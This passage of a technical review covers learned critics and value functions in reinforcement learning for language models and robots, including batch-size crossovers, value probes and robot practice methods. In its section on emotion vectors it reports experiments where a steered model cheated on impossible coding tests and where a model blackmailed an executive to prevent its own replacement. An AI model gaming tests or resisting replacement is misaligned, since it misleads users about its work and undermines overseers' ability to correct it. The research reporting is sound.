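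B* = (c²_PPO ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

In the example, the crossover B* is about 2,200. If PPO relied less on its critic and had an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1,000, B* would be about 8,300. If both noise scales doubled, as they might on longer tasks, B* would double too.

The researchers tested the cosine formula on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. It predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. They didn't repeat this test in language model training, where the optimiser changes the direction of each update and the link to the true gradient is weaker.

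### Where the critic helped

The table gives the language models' average test scores in per cent. Before training, the scores were 20.0 in maths and 18.0 in the terminal tasks. The critic columns show results for the best PPO setting at each batch size, which biases the comparison slightly in PPO's favour.

| Attempts per update | Maths, GRPO | Maths, critic | Terminal, GRPO | Terminal, critic |
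|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | | |
| 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | | |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | | |
| 128 | | | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | | |
| 512 | | | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | | |
| 2,048 | | | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | | |

In maths, PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 attempts per update and by 1.9 with 16, but its lead was gone by 1,024. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points, and the two methods were level at 2,048. PPO that relied heavily on its critic did worst with large batches, as the cosine formula predicts. In maths, this version scored 46.3 with 1,024 attempts, two points below GRPO.

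The control tasks isolate the effect of length better, because the researchers could change the horizon without changing the rest of the task. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with lighter bootstrapping was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

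In the control tasks, most of the critic's benefit seems to have come from predicting the outcome to expect from each state, not from judging actions before the outcome was known. Wei and colleagues also ran PPO on these tasks with λ = 1, which waits for the real outcome and uses the critic only as a baseline. At every batch size, its scores were within 0.004 of those with the lightest bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1.

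The terminal results are the most relevant to current agents but also the least certain. Each result comes from one training run, so the error estimates cover variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. The models are small by 2026 standards. The critics also saw the hidden tests and the target state of the machine, which developers don't always have.

### Showing the critic what the policy can't see

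Developers throw the critic away after training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues, who include researchers at the French company Mistral AI, set out which information is safe. Write z for what only the critic sees. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if, once the state s is fixed, z is independent of the action a:

E[b(s, z) ∇ log π(a | s)] = 0

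A reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the model wrote anything. Other attempts at the same task and their scores also meet it. The final score of the current attempt does not, because it depends on what the model is about to write. A critic given that score could predict it perfectly, so the return minus the baseline would be zero for every token and the policy would learn nothing.

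This guarantee holds only at λ = 1, where the critic serves purely as a baseline.

A reference answer can save the critic a lot of work, even though it adds no information in principle, because the question already determines the answer. In one task that Venkatraman and colleagues used, a 4-billion-parameter model fills in a Sudoku grid one cell per turn. To predict whether the model will succeed from a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to come close to solving the puzzle, while a privileged critic, which is given the solved grid, only has to compare the two grids.

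The privileged critic gave the highest reward in all four comparisons, with the largest gain over an ordinary critic in Sudoku. In the task of predicting programs' inputs and outputs, the privileged critic was given three other attempts and their scores instead of an answer. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average on this task, and the privileged critic did better than both. These are rewards on the training tasks from two or three runs each, so they measure how fast the models learned, not how well the learning carried over. The comparisons controlled for the number of attempts but not for computation.

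Other results are less encouraging. In maths, Wei and colleagues compared their privileged critic with one that received only the policy's inputs. By the last token of a response, the privileged critic explained 97 per cent of the variation in scores and the other explained 53 per cent. Yet the accuracy of the models trained with the two critics never differed by more than 0.9 points. A likely reason is that the critics were almost equally good near the start of a response. Recognising a wrong answer at the last token gives little information about which step caused the error.

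*Best Practice Critic Optimization* reports that, with about 40,000 maths problems, a critic that saw the reference answer made training faster and raised accuracy on new competition problems. With only 1,460 problems, accuracy on new problems rose faster at first but peaked sooner and then fell, a sign that the model was overfitting. On open-ended prompts, showing the critic the grading criteria improved its predictions but not the policy.

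### Mixing the critic with the group average

A critic is at its worst early in training, when the group average already works. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore combine the two in a method called TETHER, with the baseline

b = (1 − ρ) × (average score of the other attempts) + ρV

The mixing weight ρ (rho) starts at 0. After each batch, the method computes the weight that would have best predicted the scores and moves ρ partway towards it. The new weight applies only from the next batch on, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the scores it is subtracted from. Suppose the other three attempts scored 1, 0 and 0, the critic predicts 0.7 for the current state, and ρ is 0.25. The baseline is then 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.43.

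TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks in a slightly different set that included formal proofs. Compared with the group average alone, it did better on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on Sudoku. Yet ρ rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic there eventually predicted well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the ordinary critic's poor early estimates had pushed the policy in a bad direction, from which it was slow to recover. If so, a critic's average accuracy over a whole run can hide the errors that matter most.

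They also found that lowering λ very slightly, from 1 to 0.99988, clearly raised the reward in a set of reasoning puzzles with either kind of critic. At that setting, the final score of an 8,192-token response still keeps about 40 per cent of its weight at the first token. Earlier comparisons often tested 1 and 0.95 but nothing in between, so they could easily have missed the useful range.

### Critics that reason, and values without a critic

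The reasoning critic built by Shan and colleagues spends more computation on each prediction instead. It first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, and then learns by reinforcement, with the reward

1 − (r − v)²

where r is the attempt's real score and v the critic's prediction. This reward makes honesty the best strategy. If the true chance of success is 0.6, predicting 0.6 costs 0.24 on average, while predicting 1 costs 0.4.

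This critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for guessing. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and 49 per cent lower on general science questions, which were less familiar.

The effect on the policy was smaller. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 51.9 per cent on six maths tests, against 50.4 with an ordinary critic and 50.2 with GRPO. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO with an ordinary critic, so the reasoning critic would save computation only if it reached a given accuracy in fewer than half as many rounds. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning and a higher final score justify the extra computation, and they leave reducing it to later work.

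VIMPO, a method by Kang and colleagues, computes values from the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate critic. It averaged 39.5 per cent on four maths tests, against 37.4 for GRPO. With a quarter of the training rewards reversed, it scored 35.9 and GRPO 32.2, although these runs stopped after 200 updates, so shorter training also contributed to the lower scores. Each update used 768 responses, a batch size at which an ordinary critic has little advantage left in maths. A gain at that size would make VIMPO attractive if it held up, but the results come from single runs of one model with 4 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues didn't compare it with well-tuned PPO. VIMPO also needs the full next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the model, which takes extra computation.

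### One attempt per task

GRPO can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest one ends, which is a problem when attempts vary a lot in length. One attempt at repairing a program might take two minutes and another an hour. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing while attempts run, so the attempts that finished early are out of date by the time the slowest one ends. With a critic, one attempt per task is enough, and training can use it as soon as it ends.

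Hou, Li and colleagues built a method called SAO around this idea in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SAO updates the critic twice for every update of the policy, so the critic keeps up. It freezes the critic's attention layers because they had made training unstable. When it computes changes in value, it skips text the agent didn't write, such as a program's output. They tested SAO on a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, with 128 attempts per update.

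| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

The first two columns show scores on competition maths with a programming tool, and the last shows scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults on which the model scored 23.0 before training. SAO's clipping rule ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. Adding that rule to GRPO raised its maths scores by 9 and 16 points, largely because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. Switching to single attempts with a critic added about 4 points in maths and 3 in software repair, though this lead appeared only after about 400 updates. Most of SAO's maths gain over ordinary GRPO therefore comes from the clipping rule rather than the critic.

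Making only one attempt per problem also let each batch cover 128 problems instead of 16, which could have raised accuracy by itself. But when Hou and colleagues kept the single attempts and replaced the critic with the average of each problem's last eight scores, accuracy fell to 79.8 and 55.3, which suggests that the critic's predictions matter.

Another experiment simulated a user whose taste changes. The model had to write in a cute style, then a melodramatic one, then a classical one, and each piece received a single score. After each change, a policy trained with a critic recovered faster than one that used the average of the last 128 scores, because that average still reflected the old taste. GRPO can't learn in this setting because it needs several scored attempts at the same request.

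*Li²SAO* (2026) builds on this method by restoring group comparisons alongside the critic. Its tests include software tasks of up to 300 turns.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* traces much of critics' instability to two ordinary programming choices. One is to leave the critic's output unbounded. If the critic predicts 1.3 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and training makes the success less likely.

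The other choice is to divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Late in training, when the policy succeeds nearly every time, the advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. If the standard deviation is 0.02, dividing by it makes the advantages fifty times larger, even though they are mostly noise. The new method is a strong earlier version of PPO with only these two faults fixed. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the earlier version stopped improving on new problems after 100 updates, while the new method kept improving and overtook the group method. On a related model, the new method only matched the group method.

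Wei and colleagues divided their advantages in this way, so their results may understate what a critic can do with large batches. But the effect was modest on the larger set of problems in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, so it probably wouldn't move the crossover far.

### Critics at leading laboratories

At least one leading developer has gone back to using learned critics. Hou and colleagues report that the Chinese company Z.ai, where two of them were interns, used SAO to train its 750-billion-parameter open model, GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

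Z.ai had trained its earlier models with GRPO. The news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team cut attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. The switch to a learned critic shows that one can work at this scale, and that long tasks give developers a practical reason to want one. It provides little evidence of how much faster GLM-5.2 learned, because the published comparison with GRPO used the 30-billion-parameter model.

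Critics have also returned in the training of small models. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a model with about a billion parameters, describes a critic that the developers prepared with 501 updates and then used to steady their third reinforcement learning run.

### How much faster

The most favourable result for critics comes from the terminal tasks. PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8 on the two public tests, slightly above the 32.9 that GRPO scored with 512, and it used about 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The 91 excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent preparing the critic, which several runs shared. Adding all 50 to a single run would bring its total to about 141, or about 40 per cent of GRPO's.

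The saving looks smaller on 500 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. There, the same PPO run scored 56.1 and the GRPO run 61.5, so the two hadn't really reached the same level. Interpolating between the batch sizes that Wei and colleagues tested suggests that training without a critic would need roughly 1.1 to 2.3 times as many attempts to match PPO on the held-out tasks, and about 3 to 5 times as many to match it on the public tests. With only one training run per setting, we can't tell which estimate is more accurate. In maths, training without a critic needed about four times as many attempts with the smallest batches, but the critic gave no benefit at batch sizes of 1,024 or more.

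In the terminal tasks, PPO no longer saved computation at 2,048 attempts per update, where GRPO matched its scores with 18 to 29 per cent less. All runs in a setting had the same number of updates, so they don't show whether GRPO with small batches would have caught up with more training.

These GPU-hours don't include the machines on which the agents ran their commands, nor would they include a laboratory experiment or a person's time. The more resources an attempt uses beyond the model's own computation, the larger the batch at which a critic is still worth using. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that critics could save more by letting a policy learn from unfinished attempts, and *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) even trains on a frozen critic's scores without any rewards.

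So far, the measured gain from a learned critic is a factor of a few, and it is largest where attempts are scarce. Language models still need far more practice than a person who learns to drive in ten hours. The PPO run with 128 attempts per update needed 25,600 attempts, plus 16,000 to prepare its critic.

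## Signs of a value function inside language models

Developers discard the critic after training, and a model trained with GRPO never had one, so any evaluator in a finished language model must be part of the model itself. Researchers have looked for one, and their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. Sutskever's account of people depends on all three. The first is that value is decodable, meaning an outsider can read the chance of success from the model's internal activity. The second is that value influences behaviour, so changing the internal estimate changes what the model does. The third is that value drives learning, so the estimate affects what the model learns from an attempt.

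### Reading value from hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate network that researchers train to predict some quantity from these numbers. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that quantity.

This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hidden states also reflect things like the length and subject of a question, so a probe could predict failure just by learning that the model often gets long geometry questions wrong, even if the model never makes that connection itself.

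Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked where in the hidden state such information sits. They call each number in the hidden state a neuron. Most of their work used Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They trained their value probe by TD learning, with a score of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt, and tested it on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

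To find the neurons that mattered, Xu and colleagues ranked the probe's inputs by the size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1 per cent of the neurons as with all of them. They call the remaining neurons value neurons, and found the same pattern in Llama and Phi models and in programming and instruction-following tasks.

The predictions are only modestly accurate. In tests of four small models on two sets of questions, a question the model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The model's stated confidence scored 52%, but question length alone scored 62%, and for the smallest model, length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both sets. When the probe read the last token of a finished response instead, its score was mostly above 80%.

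A second probe predicts TD errors. Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs, estimated the value at each break from sampled completions, and took the change across a paragraph as its TD error. They kept only paragraphs with a change of more than 0.3, and trained the probe to predict the change from the average hidden state over the paragraph. Again, the probe needed only a small share of the neurons, which they named dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain. In their printed examples, one such neuron peaks where the model finds a key step and dips where it makes a mistake.

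On average, though, the signal is weak. Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28, where 1 means a perfect ordering. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correlation fell to 0.15. The cut-off also probably excludes most of a typical solution, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

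Even a weak signal can guide a search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the search kept the one that the TD-error probe scored highest. With this method, three models averaged 72.3 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Choosing at random gave 66.1 per cent, and asking the model which continuation was correct gave 67.3. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether an unfinished attempt will end correctly, and uses the prediction to decide when to abandon the attempt. In both cases an outside procedure acts on the value, so these results support only the claim that value can be decoded.

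### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model itself needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 per cent on MATH500 before the change. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, alongside the results for three other ways of choosing the 1 per cent.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
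|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The next-token neurons come from a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a standard method for finding the important parts of a network from the sizes of its weights and activations.

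Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 54.9. The damage also seemed selective. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 82.2 to 66.2 on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 on one and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 on the other.

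This looks like good evidence that the model uses a value estimate to reason, but more general damage could produce the same pattern, because a factual answer takes a few words and a solution can take hundreds of tokens. If the removal gave each token a 1-in-200 chance of an error that ruins the answer, a five-token answer would avoid such an error about 98 per cent of the time, but a 300-token solution would do so only 22 per cent of the time.

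Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two problems. Probes trained on different attempts might pick out different neurons, and some of the chosen neurons may simply be ones with very large activations. Setting such neurons to zero can disrupt everything the later layers compute, whatever the neurons represent. The selection method may be biased towards them, because the gradient for each probe weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. The neurons Wanda selects have nothing to do with reward, yet removing them from layer 3 lowered the score by 27 points.

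The researchers tested four known types of outsized activation or weight in layer 2. The type with the largest effect lowered accuracy to 65.8 per cent, while the value neurons lowered it to 37.0 per cent, so large activations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers still list the overlap as unresolved. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that helped them interpret the results.

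A stronger test would set each neuron's activation to its usual level instead of zero, and compare value neurons with other neurons whose activations are typically as large. It would also raise and lower the value estimate, which gives much more specific predictions than a collapse in accuracy. If the neurons represent value, lowering their activations partway through a sound solution should make the model look for another approach while its algebra stays correct. Raising them should make it persist with a bad approach.

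### Pushing a model towards success or failure

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) have come closer to this kind of test, though with a different signal. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, they trained language models to move through a maze of emoji. One emoji earned a reward, one a punishment and one nothing, and they chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index. They then compared the hidden states for moves that led to the rewarded and punished emoji to get a direction for each.

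Researchers can steer a model by adding such a direction to its hidden states while it generates text. On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with the punishment direction made the models give negative reports about themselves, express uncertainty, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping which emoji earned the reward didn't change the result.

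*How's it going*, Han's summary of the work, adds that the reward direction was more active on correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions than on incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. The researchers call this direction a functional welfare axis because it represents how well things are going for the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

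This is better evidence than the ablations provide that something like value influences behaviour, because a low value estimate should produce backtracking and doubt. But a value function has to predict the return, and when a reader asked whether the directions tracked the total reward of an attempt, Han didn't know. A general sense that the attempt is going badly could have the same effects without being calibrated to the model's chance of success.

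### Emotion concepts in Claude

The punishment direction also lined up with negative emotion concepts, which Anthropic researchers have studied in much more detail. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. To get a direction, or vector, for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

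These vectors influence the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, like those used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a preference of roughly 77 per cent. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303 points.

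They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of attempts when steered strongly away from the "desperate" vector, and in about 70 per cent when steered strongly towards it. Steering with the "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In one unsteered attempt, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as tests failed and fell once a cheat had passed them, much as one would expect from an estimate of how the task was going.

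The vectors can also reflect a judgement of the situation that differs from what anyone in it expresses. When a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the vectors encode knowledge of how characters feel. They respond the same way to the user, the assistant and people in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's, but none reserved for the assistant. A value function, by contrast, belongs to one agent and has to change with that agent's ability.

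The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next stretch of text. This doesn't rule them out as a value function, which can be computed afresh in every state. But a value function must predict how the attempt will end, and the experiments compared the vectors with preferences and behaviour rather than with measured chances of success.

Another result is evidence against a single scale from good to bad. In a simulated office, an early version of the model could stop its own replacement by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of attempts, and in 72 per cent with moderate steering towards "desperate". Steering towards "happy" made blackmail less common, but so did steering towards "sad". If both vectors acted only through a shared estimate of value, they should have had opposite effects on the blackmail rate.

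The model probably uses its knowledge of characters to play the assistant, so when the assistant is desperate, it acts as a desperate character would. That knowledge can partly serve as an evaluator, but it also brings in human habits that have little to do with maximising reward.

### Whether pre-training supplies an evaluator

Patel asked Sutskever whether something like a value function might come implicitly from pre-training. Sutskever thought it could, but called this "not 100% obvious". Research since then suggests that pre-training supplies at least part of a value function.

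Xu and colleagues trained value probes on a Qwen model before reinforcement learning and on two versions after it, one trained with PPO. About 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent of neurons were the same before and after, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Neurons with large activations would probably also stay the same, so this evidence has the same weakness as the ablations. Han and colleagues found that their directions had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, including models with only pre-training. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion activity was broadly similar before and after Claude's later training, though that training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" less active.

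There is a theoretical reason to expect a good policy to contain information about value. In an idealised case that Xu and colleagues describe, the best policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where τ (tau) sets how random the choices are. But the right-hand side is an advantage, which says less than a value. An agent choosing between options worth 0.9 and 0.8 has the same probabilities as one choosing between 0.2 and 0.1. A policy could therefore be perfect without representing whether it is likely to succeed.

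A more convincing reason for a language model to have a value function is that it would help the model predict text. Human writing describes many attempts to do things, and what comes next depends on how well they go. A failing proof is often followed by a correction, and, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a desperate character chooses differently from a calm one. But people made most of these attempts, so a model that has learned how they usually end must still learn how often it succeeds itself. None of these studies shows that a model's estimate of its own success is as robust as Sutskever believes people's estimates are.

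### From representing value to learning from it

An internal value estimate does not directly affect training with GRPO, which computes advantages from final scores alone. The estimate can help only indirectly, for example by making the model go back and correct an error, which changes the attempts it learns from.

Engineers can use a language model's internal signals of likely success to train it. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear probe on the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about each token, then used the probe's prediction of success as the baseline. Their method, POISE, has the policy attempt each question twice and predicts the baseline for each attempt from the hidden states of the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the response. The probe often predicted success more accurately than a separate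 critic as large as the policy. With equal computation, POISE also did better than DAPO across six kinds of task. But it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't use the model's internal signals about which step went wrong.

Han suggests that models may use the welfare axis to learn what to do during reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the effects also appeared when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, which involves no reward.

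The best evidence that an internal value signal drives learning comes from models that learn within a single prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three reinforcement learning tasks as text, so it could use the rewards it had already read about to improve its choices. They found internal signals that closely matched TD errors, and interventions on these signals indicated that the model used them to compute action values. Nobody had built a critic into the model or trained it to produce such signals. But this kind of learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effects don't last beyond the prompt.

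## Value functions in robots and in agents that keep learning

Robots that practise are a closer comparison to a learner driver than a language model learning within a prompt, because the driver's practice has to leave a lasting change. A critic should help this kind of learner most, because a robot's attempts take real time and can break things. Roboticists have largely kept using learned value functions, and since late 2025 several groups have used them to improve large pre-trained robot models on real tasks.

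### How Recap turns practice into a better policy

The company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn mainly by imitating people who operate a robot remotely. According to the company's post *π∗0.6* (2025), imitation rarely makes a robot reliable because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake.

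*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method that adds practice to a robot's training. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The developers then train a value function on everything collected so far, use it to judge the robot's movements, and retrain the policy.

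The reward is −1 for every time step, at 50 steps a second, until the task is done, with a large extra penalty for failure. If success is certain, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns the value function from how each attempt ended, without bootstrapping. It predicts the results of the mixture of human operators and earlier policies that produced the data, rather than those of the current policy. Amin and colleagues accept this because they found the method simple and highly reliable.

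To judge a movement, Recap compares two predictions one second apart:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go, and a second, or 50 steps, later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot made two seconds' progress in one. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 1,100 steps, the advantage is −150. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle may fail only later, when it tries to insert it, but a good value function drops at the moment of the grasp.

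A policy gradient is hard to compute for this kind of model, so Recap uses the advantages as labels. It adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each training example, with the threshold usually set so that about 40 per cent of the practice data is positive. Operators' corrections always count as positive. The model learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, together with the labels. When it goes to work, the developers give it the positive label. By Bayes' rule, its policy is then

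π(a | s, positive) = π(a | s) × p(positive | s, a) / p(positive | s)

Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter well in 20 per cent of attempts, and the value function gives a positive label to 90 per cent of good grasps and 10 per cent of bad ones. Good grasps then make up 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69 per cent, of those labelled positive. Even a value function that mislabels one grasp in ten can therefore improve the policy a great deal in one round.

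### What the robots gained

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and the most varied laundry task, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Throughput measures how fast the robot works after training, not how fast it learned.

The gains sometimes took more than one round to appear. With T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised throughput by 50 per cent. With boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

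The method could also remove a particular fault. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, but its appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment, so human help may have contributed.

On the T-shirt task, Recap also reached far higher throughput than PPO and another standard method with the same data, but those methods use a value function too. Amin and colleagues didn't compare Recap with a robot that simply imitated its own successful attempts, so their results show that practice helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the value function.

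### Fleets with and without a value function

Two later studies come closer to that comparison. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots that restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. They first trained the policy and its critic on stored data, then kept updating both for four hours while the robots worked, with operators stepping in when necessary.

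Their critic learns by bootstrapping and is deliberately a little optimistic. Suppose the robots have tried five actions in similar situations, and the critic scores those actions at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, but the method might bootstrap from the 80th percentile, 0.6. This assumes the robot will choose better than average among actions it has tried, without relying on scores for untried actions. When the scores are widely spread, the method uses a lower percentile.

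On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes, human graders scored each stage from 0 to 1. The policy's average rose from 0.79 before the four hours to 0.91 after. The researchers' own version of Recap reached 0.77, and a method that imitates successful attempts and corrections reached 0.73. This is reasonable evidence that learned values help, although the policy also learned from failures and deliberately explored mistakes, which the imitation method didn't use.

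In contrast, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes FERT, a method that outperformed Recap without a value function. When a robot fails, FERT searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments that look similar to the last few seconds before the failure. It then trains the policy by imitation, using those moments more often. Averaged over five tasks, FERT raised success from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent on robots that had not taken part in the training. Recap averaged 85.8 per cent, and on packing a phone into its box it succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time, below the starting policy's 79.2.

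The comparison gives FERT an advantage, because Recap got only one round of practice and its earlier gains on boxes had taken two. FERT also needs a lot of experience. With 8 robots it made the policy worse on two tasks, and its best result on phone packaging used 96 robots.

Still, the result shows that a robot can improve without a critic if something else directs its practice. With 16 robots on phone packaging, FERT reached 86.7 per cent, while imitating all successes equally gave 64.2 per cent, well below the starting policy. Searching for the moments before a failure is a crude form of credit assignment. It should work well when the mistake comes shortly before the failure, but less well in cases like the portafilter, where the bad grasp may come much earlier.

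### Minutes of practice on the hardest part

A robot can learn much faster if it practises only the difficult part of a task. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence froze the large model and trained a small policy and a small critic on a compressed summary of its internal activity. The large model proposes a short sequence of movements, ã, and the small policy learns an edited version, a, that minimises

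−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The policy therefore favors movements that the critic scores highly, with a penalty, set by β, for departing from the large model's proposal.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that practice raised a robot's success at inserting a screw from 20 to 65 per cent. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable required only 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours. The median insertion then took 66 time steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 228 steps for the original model and 146 for human operators. Half the robot's insertions were faster than any human demonstration in its training data.

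The result also depended on a penalty for departing from the large model's proposal. Removing that penalty lowered performance more than removing any other part of the method. A critic trained on so little data seems useful mainly for choosing among movements that are already nearly right.

### Hours of practice compared with a learner driver

The amounts of practice in these studies are close enough to Sutskever's ten hours to compare.

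| Learner and task | Practice | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager learning to drive | About 10 hours | Years of seeing, moving and watching traffic |
| *RL Token*, Ethernet cable | 15 minutes of robot data | Pre-trained model, 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues, each long task | About 12 robot-hours | Pre-trained model, demonstrations and earlier attempts |
| Recap, T-shirts and shorts | Up to about 33 robot-hours | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks |
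| Recap, espresso | Up to about 47 robot-hours | The same, plus demonstrations of the task |
| FERT, phone packaging | About 650 robot-hours | Pre-trained model, demonstrations and corrections |

The Recap figures assume that every attempt ran to its 200-second limit. The 12 hours come from three robots working for four hours each, and the 650 hours come from 96 robots working for almost seven hours each.

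A robot with a value function can improve at a real task in roughly the time a teenager spends learning to drive. But the tasks are much narrower than driving in traffic, and one of them, plugging in a cable, takes most people no practice. The robots could also usually do the task some of the time before they practised, and they had human teachers who demonstrated the tasks, marked the results and often corrected mistakes. These studies support the idea that an evaluator helps a prepared learner refine a skill quickly, but they don't show that an evaluator explains how the learner became prepared.

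### Predicting values as categories

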